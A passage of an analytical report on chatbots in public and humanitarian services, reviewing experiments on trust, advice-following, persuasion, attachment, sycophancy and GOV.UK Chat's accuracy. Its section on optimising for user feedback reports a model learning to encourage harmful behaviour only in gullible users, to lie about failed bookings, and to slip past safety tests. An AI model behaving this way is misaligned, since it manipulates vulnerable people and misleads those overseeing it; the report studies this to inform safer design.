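Among people without a chatbot, 46% agreed that AI is trustworthy, compared with 53–59% of those who had one. Support for government use of such tools rose from 63% to 72–77%. Yet people who had a chatbot answered fewer questions correctly. They were also more likely to say that the task hadn't been challenging. This may explain why they trusted AI more despite doing worse, since people can tell when a task feels easy but not when they have got the rent law wrong.

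The statement of risks made no difference to trust in AI, which was 59% with both whole-page designs. BIT concludes that exposure to a chatbot changes attitudes more than knowledge does. But BIT asked about AI in general, and a good warning could make a tenant check the notice period without changing her opinion of AI, which is the effect an operator should want. Wording and placement may also matter, and GOV.UK Chat's designers have since reworked their warnings.

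About 40% of the people who had a chatbot sent it a message, and these users scored higher than the people who ignored it. BIT warns that this difference could be due to self-selection, because people chose whether to use the chatbot, and the more engaged ones might have done better without it.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that, without a chatbot, 500 of 1,000 people are careful and would score 5 out of 6, while the other 500 are in a hurry and would score 3. The average is 4. Everyone is then offered a chatbot that lowers each user's score by 0.25. Because careful people try more things, 350 of them use it, compared with 50 of the hurried ones. Users then average 4.5 and non-users 3.5, so the chatbot appears to add a point, although it harmed everyone who used it. The harm shows only in the overall average, which falls from 4 to 3.9.

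The random assignment supports a fairer comparison. Let u be the chatbot's average effect on people who use it and n its effect on those who have it but don't. With 40% using it, the overall effect is

0.4u + 0.6n.

BIT found that adding the chatbot made the service as a whole worse at informing people. If the chatbot had no effect on people who ignored it, its average effect on users must have been negative and 2.5 times as large as the overall effect. It can have helped users on average only if it harmed the people who ignored it, with an average loss of more than two thirds of the average user's gain. This is possible, since the corner chatbots opened by themselves after 15 seconds and may have distracted people from the page.

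The trial put chatbots at a disadvantage by starting participants on the right page. A real tenant may not know which of thousands of pages to read, and BIT expects chatbots to help more with that search. The trial also used models from 2023, which were much weaker than today's. But a better model may not solve the problem, because BIT warns that even accurate information from a chatbot can reduce what people understand.

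BIT also recommends expanding simple AI tools in government, partly because they are likely to build trust and familiarity. Its own results are a reason for caution, because participants came to trust AI more while getting worse answers. An operator shouldn't count that kind of trust as a success.

### Personal advice and what people did with it

BIT's participants answered questions about an imaginary landlord, but those in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) discussed their own lives. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

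By then, 75.6% of the people with a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies. The 16-point difference is a better measure of what was special about the personal conversations than the 75.6% figure alone. All these figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how much advice they followed.

Luettgau and colleagues told all participants that the advice came from a language model and to treat it with caution. There was no comparison group without this warning, so the trial can't show how much difference it made. But an operator who adds a similar warning to a chatbot shouldn't expect most users to stop following the chatbot's advice.

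Luettgau and colleagues had language models rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the ratings were not reliably related to whether advice was followed. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. The researchers see this as a sign that people may not adjust their reliance to the risk.

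The reliance threshold suggests a more charitable reading. Higher stakes raise the threshold, but if a person thinks the advice is right nine times in ten, her confidence may exceed it whether the stakes are low or high. She trusts the advice too much only if it is much worse than she thinks, and the advice in this trial was mostly harmless. The researchers' filter flagged messages for removal before participants saw them, and a later manual review found that 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether people would have noticed bad advice.

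In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often, and were more willing to say "I don't know", when the researchers made money depend on their answers. Getting AI advice made them less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong. The woman in Mexico can't suspend judgement, because she has to sleep somewhere tonight.

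Giving the model personal information about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the model had only questionnaire answers, and a service that stores months of conversations would have far more information. That could make its advice fit the person better, but the data an operator collects can also increase the operator's influence over the person who provided it.

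The advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but there was no difference after two to three weeks. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the advice probably wasn't the cause. This result matters most for services that offer emotional support, and less for services such as shelter lists, which are meant to get people indoors and would be poorly tested by a mood questionnaire.

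### When the service also asks for something

An organization that runs an AI support service may want something from its users, such as permission to keep their messages or a personal story for a fundraising campaign. An experiment with real donations suggests how effective the AI could be at persuading them to agree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After a text chat of about ten minutes, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

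Compared with people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, those who talked to a human canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to an AI canvasser gave 21.3 pence more. The researchers hadn't told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI canvasser mainly got donors to give larger amounts, but it also raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the human canvassers did.

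The researchers had instructed the model to persuade people to donate by describing what a donation achieves, so this was not a by-product of ordinary conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with no such goal. The 572 participants included advisers and people deciding how to split a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a malaria charity. The deciders talked to an AI, to another participant or to nobody. They rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

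The same model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts when asked directly how to split the money. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average when it named a sum, almost the same as the human advisers. It affirmed participants' existing plans in 87% of its conversations, while the human advisers did so in 47% of theirs. Participants found advisers less manipulative the more those advisers seemed to agree with them.

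The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, including the model, the charity, the sum and whether people knew they were talking to an AI. But together they suggest that what people give depends more on the operator's instructions than on their trust in the adviser. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. The AI in that study raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the study found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. So an operator can't cite unchanged opinions as proof that its chatbot puts no pressure on people.

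A user can't see these instructions and probably can't detect false claims. In the attitude experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran alongside the donation test, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In earlier research, labeling a text as AI-made didn't reduce its persuasive effect.

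Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages did make it less persuasive. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and added a delay of about 90 seconds, it was no more persuasive than champion debaters who had trained against it. They tested this on political opinions, not donations. Still, an operator that wants its users to decide freely could at least keep any request short and separate from the help, since even a polite question about data may sound like a condition in a conversation about shelter.

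About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This is reassuring for a charity's repeat donors, who can change their minds, but less so for a refugee who agrees to share her location or her relatives' names, because she only has to be persuaded once and the operator may keep the data for years.

### Paid volunteers and people in need

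Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who could ignore the AI and be no worse off than before. In the terms of the reliance threshold, their outside option was comfortable, so the share who followed advice may underestimate how many people in crisis would. However, the volunteers also risked little by following the advice. A person who could lose an asylum case might be more suspicious than they were, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

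The donation results are also hard to apply to humanitarian services. Participants gave away part of a bonus that the researchers had just offered them, and they could refuse without losing anything. A mother who fears she will lose a bed if she refuses may agree even if the chatbot is bad at persuading. Participants in the persuasion experiments were also fluent in English, while many people who write to a service like Signpost use a second language or read an automatic translation.

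Ethics committees have good reasons to keep people in crisis out of experiments. It would be irresponsible, for example, to give a frightened family a false list of shelters to see whether they walk to the first address. Luettgau and colleagues avoided crisis use and told participants where to find mental health support. Most of the studies also covered a single conversation, whereas trials of emotional attachment follow people for longer.

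An operator could still randomise harmless features of a real service. For example, it could include a legal aid office's number and the deadline for calling in half of its answers about deadlines, then count how many people in each group called the office before they acted. This would measure whether people in need check advice when checking is made easy, which none of these experiments tested.

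## Experiments on how dependence grows

A single conversation can show whether someone follows an adviser, but dependence takes longer to develop. It could grow through habit, if a user opens the chatbot without considering asking anyone else, or through attachment, if she comes to want its company. She could also forget how to do the task herself, or lose touch with the people who used to help her. Two research teams have followed people for about a month to study how these changes begin. They mostly measured attachment, because it is much easier to measure people's feelings about a chatbot with a questionnaire than to measure how they would manage without it.

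### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to one of three types of conversation, which made nine groups. Some people chose their own topics, while others had a new prompt every day, either a personal one, such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

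Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with family and friends, "emotional dependence" and "problematic use". Emotional dependence meant distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. Most people scored far below the top of these scales. After a week with the chatbot, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

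People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it. They also socialised less and reported more problematic use. These results held after the researchers adjusted for each person's score at the start. The trial can't establish that long conversations with a chatbot isolate people, because participants chose how long to use it. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individuals ranging from 1 minute to almost 28.

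Adjusting for the starting scores doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and everybody starts with a loneliness score of 2 and chats for 5 minutes a day. In the second week, a fifth of them go through a break-up. Their loneliness rises to 3, which leads them to chat for 15 minutes a day. At the end, each extra minute of daily use goes with 0.1 points more loneliness.

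The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Random assignment does allow a comparison between the versions. With usage time held constant, people who used either voice scored lower on emotional dependence than people who typed, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. But people also talked to the voices for longer (6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 for text). If a voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking, holding time constant removes that harm from the comparison, so we can't conclude that voice is the safer choice for a support service.

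Among people who chatted for longer, those with impersonal prompts were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those with open conversation. This is relevant to operators whose users mostly ask practical questions, who may assume that only companion chatbots have this problem. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but they answered the trust questions at the end, so either could have led to the other.

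### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

To find out how a chatbot's manner affects people, researchers have to change the manner and keep everything else the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by changing the model's internal calculations.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer. To find theirs, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking or claiming to have feelings, and the other kept its distance. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly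 replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. If h stands for the activations and v for the vector, the model continues its calculation with

h + λv,

where λ sets the strength. The trial used five settings, from −1 (the most distant) to +1 (the most friendly), and at 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual.

The researchers steered the model to be friendly instead of giving it a written instruction, because users can override such an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

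In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to chat with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the friendliness setting, the subject (emotional matters or government policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately because, although the two usually go together, people with an addiction can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They measured liking with ratings after each conversation. Their main measure of wanting was whether people agreed, at the end of each week, that they felt sad the conversations were over. The table compares people who had either of the two friendly settings with people who had either of the two distant ones.

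| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Friendly versions compared with distant ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful | No reliable difference |
| "The AI understands me" and similar statements | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

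People gradually tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the distant ones. Yet the friendly versions left people wanting more of their company, as shown by sadness at the end of each week, which grew faster with those versions. The feeling of being understood declined over the same weeks. After a month, the friendly versions had made no measurable difference to emotional health, a combined score for well-being, anxiety and depression (0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05).

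The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid task. The pay was the same in every group, so losing it can't explain why the friendly versions had the larger effect.

Participants' behavior supports this less clearly than their self-reports. At the end they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. But many people who used the coldest version also said goodbye, so the friendly and distant groups didn't differ reliably overall. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one or the other.

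Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. That share isn't alarming in itself, because a quarter of people would fit the description if wanting and liking were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who had a friendly version than among those who had a distant one, or one more person in every 23. With a friendly version and emotional topics together, it was one more in every 11.

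Attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of +0.5, and at +1, the friendliest setting, the chatbot seemed to put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models on the same scale, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.3. An operator who uses an ordinary model with its default manner may therefore get a chatbot that encourages attachment without asking for one. Deleting the chat history probably wouldn't prevent this, because memory made little difference in the trial, and people thought the friendly versions remembered them better even when those versions had no memory.

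The subject of conversation also matters for services that offer emotional support. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy. Part of this gap comes from the questions, which asked whether people wished they could discuss their problems with the AI or had acted on its advice. People debating policy have less reason to do either. But the gap also grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which the wording of the questions doesn't explain. The group that discussed emotional topics also finished with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 standard deviations.

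Fang and colleagues found the opposite, that discussing personal topics was associated with slightly less emotional dependence than open conversation. The trials compared different things and measured dependence differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to give an operator a simple rule about which subjects are safe.

The steering vector changed not only friendliness but also sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. On a standard sycophancy test, the model scored 37% at a setting of −1.5 and 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its friendly versions probably also agreed with people more. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from agreement rather than warmth.

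### Flattery and the wish to return

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested agreement directly. To measure how common it is, they first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

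800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more. They were 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

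The 13% is hard to interpret because the chatbot that didn't flatter people condemned them. The experiment didn't test a chatbot that listened, asked what the other person might have felt and withheld judgment. People may have wanted to return to the flattering chatbot because it flattered them, or because they disliked being told off by the other one. Operators need to know which explanation is right, because a neutral chatbot might keep its users without flattering them.

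"Dependence" in the title is also too strong a word for what was measured. After one session, people said they would probably use the model again, but the study did not track whether they did.

For the *Science* version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which 801 people read a reply that supposedly came from a person or an AI. The flattering reply distorted people's judgement of the conflict about equally in both cases. In another experiment the researchers varied the tone, and a warm, casual style made no difference to people's judgement either. So at least in these conflicts, it was agreement that changed people's minds. Tone still had some effect on whether people wanted to return, since flattery increased that wish less when the wording was friendly.

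The flattering chatbot pleased people, but it also made them less willing to apologise to someone they knew. Someone who follows such advice for long enough may have fewer people to turn to and more reason to ask the chatbot. The experiment tested only the first step of this process, and it measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

### How a model learns to exploit gullible users

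People also rated the flattering answers higher in quality. This becomes a problem when a company uses such ratings to train its model. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a model to produce more of whatever earned a high reward. If the reward is the user's approval, the model will learn whatever wins approval, including behavior that nobody intended.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and gave almost entirely acceptable answers. In one scenario, it acted as a therapist for users tempted by, for example, drugs or violence. Another copy of the model played these users and rated each answer thumbs up or thumbs down.

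Most of the simulated people approved of sound advice. A small group, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the therapist, approved when the therapist encouraged them to give in. The researchers trained the model on the approved and disapproved answers, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the process.

Even when the gullible group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving everyone else proper advice. When the researchers gave the trained model two cases that differed only in the person's character, it encouraged the gullible person and advised the other responsibly.

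The model learns to treat gullible users differently without being told to look for them. Its answers vary by chance, and some are a little more indulgent than others. Training makes the indulgent answers rarer overall because most users reject them, but more common in conversations that look like those of gullible users, who reward them. After several rounds of training, these small differences grow into two distinct ways of treating people.

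A hypothetical example shows why a group of 2% is large enough. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 20% approve of indulgent advice, while these percentages are reversed for gullible users.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 88.6% |
| Indulges everyone | 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 90% = 21.4% |
| Indulges only gullible users | 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 90% = 90.0% |

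Indulging everyone would give a very low approval score, but indulging only the gullible users gives the highest score. If g is the gullible share, the gain over sound advice for everyone is g × (90% − 20%), which is positive however small g is. An operator who watches only the average would see satisfaction rise by 1.4 points and might consider the change a success.

Williams and colleagues got the same result when the notes didn't describe these users as gullible, as long as the model had some other way to tell them apart. In a real support service, the clue might be that somebody writes at three in the morning or mentions having nobody else to ask.

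Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, but those tests were a poor guide to whether the model would give harmful advice. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and offensive language, presumably because the test questions contained none of the clues that triggered the harmful advice.

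The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a scenario where the chatbot's ticket-booking software failed and the user couldn't see the error. After ordinary training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it no longer lied but learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination. For a mother who needs a shelter, the equivalent failures would be a chatbot that claims to have reserved a bed when it hasn't, and one that persuades her she doesn't need a bed.

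The study used only simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance what those users would approve of. Real approval is much messier, which might make a group of 2% hard to pick out. The models were also small and are now old, although the same kind of behaviour emerged in a larger model from another company. The study therefore shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does.

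An aid organisation that rents its model from a supplier doesn't usually run this kind of training, and it may not know whether the supplier does. But its staff could cause a milder version of the same effect if they rewrite the chatbot's instructions every month and always keep the version with more thumbs up. This also selects for approval, so the chatbot may become more flattering without anyone intending it.

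### A chatbot for women in a war zone

The people in these trials weren't in crisis, but a much smaller trial from Ukraine involved women with anxiety disorders in active war zones. Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 104 women to either daily support from an AI chatbot called Friend or an hour of psychotherapy three times a week.

| Anxiety scale | Fall with the chatbot | Fall with a therapist |
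|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | 30% | 45% |
| Beck | 35% | 50% |

The therapy group improved more on both scales, and the women were less emotionally engaged with the chatbot. Still, the chatbot group's anxiety fell by about two thirds as much as the therapy group's, and three hours of therapy a week is far more than most people in a war zone can get. Spytska recommends combining chatbots with therapy.

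The trial is good evidence that therapists helped more than the chatbot, but it had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the chatbot. Anxiety often declines without treatment, particularly among people who were at their worst when they joined a study. For a woman who has no therapist, the comparison between the chatbot and no treatment matters most. However, *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, concludes that therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa appear to reduce anxiety and depression in the short term.

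Dropout could also affect the results, and the trial's abstract gives no figure for it. Suppose 50 women start with a chatbot, ten leave because it isn't helping, and the other 40 improve by 30%. If the ten who left didn't improve, the average improvement across all 50 is 24%.

The abstract also reports only anxiety, which doesn't show whether the women came to depend on Friend. One woman might learn a breathing exercise from the chatbot and use it on her own, while another might be able to calm down only with the chatbot open. Their anxiety scores could be identical at the end of the treatment, but the second woman would struggle to calm down if the phone network failed. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure their anxiety again some weeks after taking the chatbot away.

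*Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* also describes a chatbot called "Friend", which became available on the messaging app Telegram on the second day of Russia's full-scale invasion and has had more than 100,000 users. It follows a fixed decision tree and uses no AI, whereas Spytska describes her "Friend" as AI-powered. The two may be different tools or versions of one tool. Whether a chatbot uses AI matters for dependence because a decision tree can't learn to flatter users.

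### Habit, lost skill and lost contacts

Attachment is the possible route to dependence with the best experimental support, because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how friendly the AI was and found that friendliness increased attachment. The evidence for the other routes is much weaker.

Habit is hard to study when researchers ask people to come back every day. In the ChatGPT trial, average daily use hardly changed over the four weeks. This gives no sign of a growing habit, but most people were doing only the five minutes required of them. A better test would let people stop whenever they liked, keep paying them either way, and count who carried on.

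Fang and colleagues suggest that lost skill may explain why impersonal conversations went with more dependence among heavy users. In their account, people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and lose confidence in their own, but they leave this as a question for later research. An experiment could test for lost skill by giving one group a chatbot that explains official letters and another group no such help. After two months, both groups would have to find the deadline in a new letter without assistance. If the chatbot group did worse, they would have lost a skill, or failed to learn one that the others had picked up. Neither of the month-long trials included such a test.

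Loss of social contact has been easier to measure, and the results so far are mildly reassuring. Heavy users in the ChatGPT trial saw less of other people, but a break-up or a bad month could explain both the heavy use and the reduced contact. Kirk and colleagues, who assigned the chatbot's manner at random, found no reliable effect on a score that combined loneliness with social contact. The friendly versions scored 0.04 standard deviations better than the distant ones, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. But a few minutes of use each weekday leaves plenty of time for friends, and a month is short compared with the time most friendships take to fade.

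Trials like these also can't detect the loss of contact that may matter most for public services. When an advice office closes because a chatbot has taken over its work, everyone in the town loses the office, including people who never used the chatbot. If researchers randomly gave half the residents a chatbot, both halves would still have the same offices to go to, so the trial would find no difference between them. To measure this kind of dependence, researchers would have to compare whole towns or districts with and without the chatbot, and record which other services were still open a few years later.

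## Tests of public and humanitarian chatbots in use

In a pilot, people ask a chatbot their own questions, which the laboratory experiments could only imitate. But the organisation running the pilot usually also chooses the standard for judging the chatbot, the sample and the figures it publishes. The British government has published several years of results for GOV.UK Chat, from its first mistakes to its launch.

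### GOV.UK Chat from first experiment to launch

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first version of its chatbot in 2023. It connected an OpenAI model to the site's pages by retrieval, the method Signpost uses, and tested the chatbot in five phases. The first three were internal, and colleagues from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 people to the fifth.

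The survey that followed had 157 respondents. According to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the answers weren't accurate enough for a government site, and in a few cases the chatbot presented false information as fact. Some users underestimated or dismissed this risk because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. They extended their trust in an organisation to its software, as may have happened with the SOLIS bot in Lebanon. Because a language model wrote the answers here, the software was less reliable than the government's name led these users to expect.

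Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes how the designers tried to correct this. They found that some users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought nothing from GOV.UK could be wrong, or that they would spot any mistake themselves. Someone who holds the first or last belief can agree with a warning about inaccurate answers without changing how they use the chatbot.

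A short warning on the start page didn't work well enough, and neither did a separate page before the chat. The designers then moved the warnings into the chat as a series of timed messages, so people could read each one before the next appeared. Users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained that a model can state false information confidently, and that all generative AI has this limitation.

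After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat could give inaccurate information. This was much higher than in earlier tests, but some of the increase may come from a change in how the team worded the question. The question also didn't test whether people act on this understanding. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, most people said they had followed a chatbot's advice despite a warning.

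The redesign also placed links to the chatbot's source pages under each answer. The team saw people follow these links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, and found that both the links and the crown logo made the chatbot look credible. A link may therefore increase trust among people who never open it. The share of users who open a link before they act would measure the safeguard better than the share who understand the warning.

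Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people with iPhones asked 2,670 questions through the GOV.UK app over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, which the team attributes to its data scientists' work and to better models. The team also counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and says that none succeeded.

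The government quietly released the chatbot to app users on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had used it, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), and demand was strongest for answers about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Some people in the pilots had wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the chatbot doesn't offer. Readers also posted their visa problems under the launch announcement, apparently expecting someone there to have access to their files. The chatbot can't help them much because it only explains published guidance, and the team describes handover to a human as a longer-term plan.

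User satisfaction hardly rose as the chatbot improved. In the survey of app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. The surveys were small and reached different people, so this comparison is rough. Users can easily notice a slow answer, but few would notice a missing condition. When the team simulated faster answers, satisfaction rose. An operator who cared only about satisfaction would therefore be tempted to sacrifice accuracy for speed. The Government Digital Service says it puts accuracy first and accepts an average wait of 10.7 seconds.

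### What 90% accuracy means

Subject experts and automated tools judge the answers and rate one accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. An answer that covers only part of the question often fails. The standard is strict, so 90% is a better result than it may sound.

If the chatbot had answered all 26,000 or so pilot questions at its latest accuracy rate, about 2,600 answers would have failed the standard, many of them because they were incomplete rather than false. The accuracy score counts every failure equally. Omitting a link to a form that the user already has is harmless, but an answer that correctly explains who can claim a benefit and leaves out the deadline could cost someone the money.

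People also ask more than one question. App users asked just over four each on average. If every answer independently had a 90% chance of passing, the chance that at least one in four would fail is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

These chatbots probably fail more often on complicated topics. Someone who receives two benefits and has just separated from her husband may get several bad answers, even if the same chatbot answers questions about renewing a driving licence well.

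The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the answers it gives, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. For a person in difficulty, getting no answer may be safer than getting a flawed one, because she knows she has to keep looking.

The team plans to raise the answer rate, which could make the service more useful but would need careful monitoring, because more people could get bad information even if accuracy barely changes. If the chatbot answered ten more of those 100 questions and got six right, accuracy would fall only from 90% to 87%, but the number of flawed answers would rise from about 9 to 13.

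### What outsiders found

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains the British tax system to people on low incomes, put common tax questions to the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers. The chatbot answered well when asked whether somebody with £5,000 in bank interest must file a tax return. It gave the relevant threshold of £10,000 and said that other factors could still require a return.

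When asked whether someone who gave a house to her sister would owe capital gains tax, the chatbot wrongly said that no tax would be due. The tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe tax even though she received no money.

The third answer was partly right. A person with a pension of £33,000 asked whether to give back a winter heating payment, and the chatbot began its answer with an unqualified "No". The rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner with a small second income might have to repay. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but a hurried reader may stop at the first word. The Government Digital Service says the chatbot does not attempt to give advice, but that is hard for a pensioner to tell when the answer begins with "No".

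LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax seemed lower than the official 90%, though it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The two findings are compatible. If, hypothetically, tax made up 30% of questions and the chatbot answered 75% of those accurately, it could still reach 90% overall by answering about 96% of the other questions accurately. The government should therefore publish accuracy by topic, particularly since tax is among the subjects people ask about most.

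Many people will never open the GOV.UK app and will instead ask ChatGPT or another general assistant the same questions. The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 63% to 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for information on subjects such as public services, health and legal matters. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested how far this trust is justified. Their project, from the Open Data Institute (a British non-profit) and its partners, covered eleven general models but not GOV.UK Chat.

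The researchers collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write questions that imaginary citizens of different ages, incomes and education might ask, along with the correct answers. This produced 22,066 pairs. The first tests used 7,355 of them, or a sample of 500 for the ChatGPT models. For each response, another model split the text into separate claims and checked each one against the expected answer. The score combines two fractions:

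P = supported claims / all claims in the response

R = supported claims / facts in the expected answer (at most 1)

score = 2PR / (P + R).

A response scores high if most of its content is supported and it covers most of the official answer. The table shows four of the eleven models.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
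| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median score than Claude 4.5 Haiku but a lower mean. Its typical answer was better, but its bad answers pulled the average down further. Those bad answers matter to someone who asks once about an eviction notice, and she can't tell whether she has received one. The models almost never declined to answer, so she would get little warning.

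These scores aren't percentages of correct answers, and they may be too harsh. A true statement counts as unsupported if the short expected answer doesn't contain it, which penalises models that make more claims. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per response than the official answer. The model that checked the claims was also small and was one of the eleven under test, although people who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with its verdicts.

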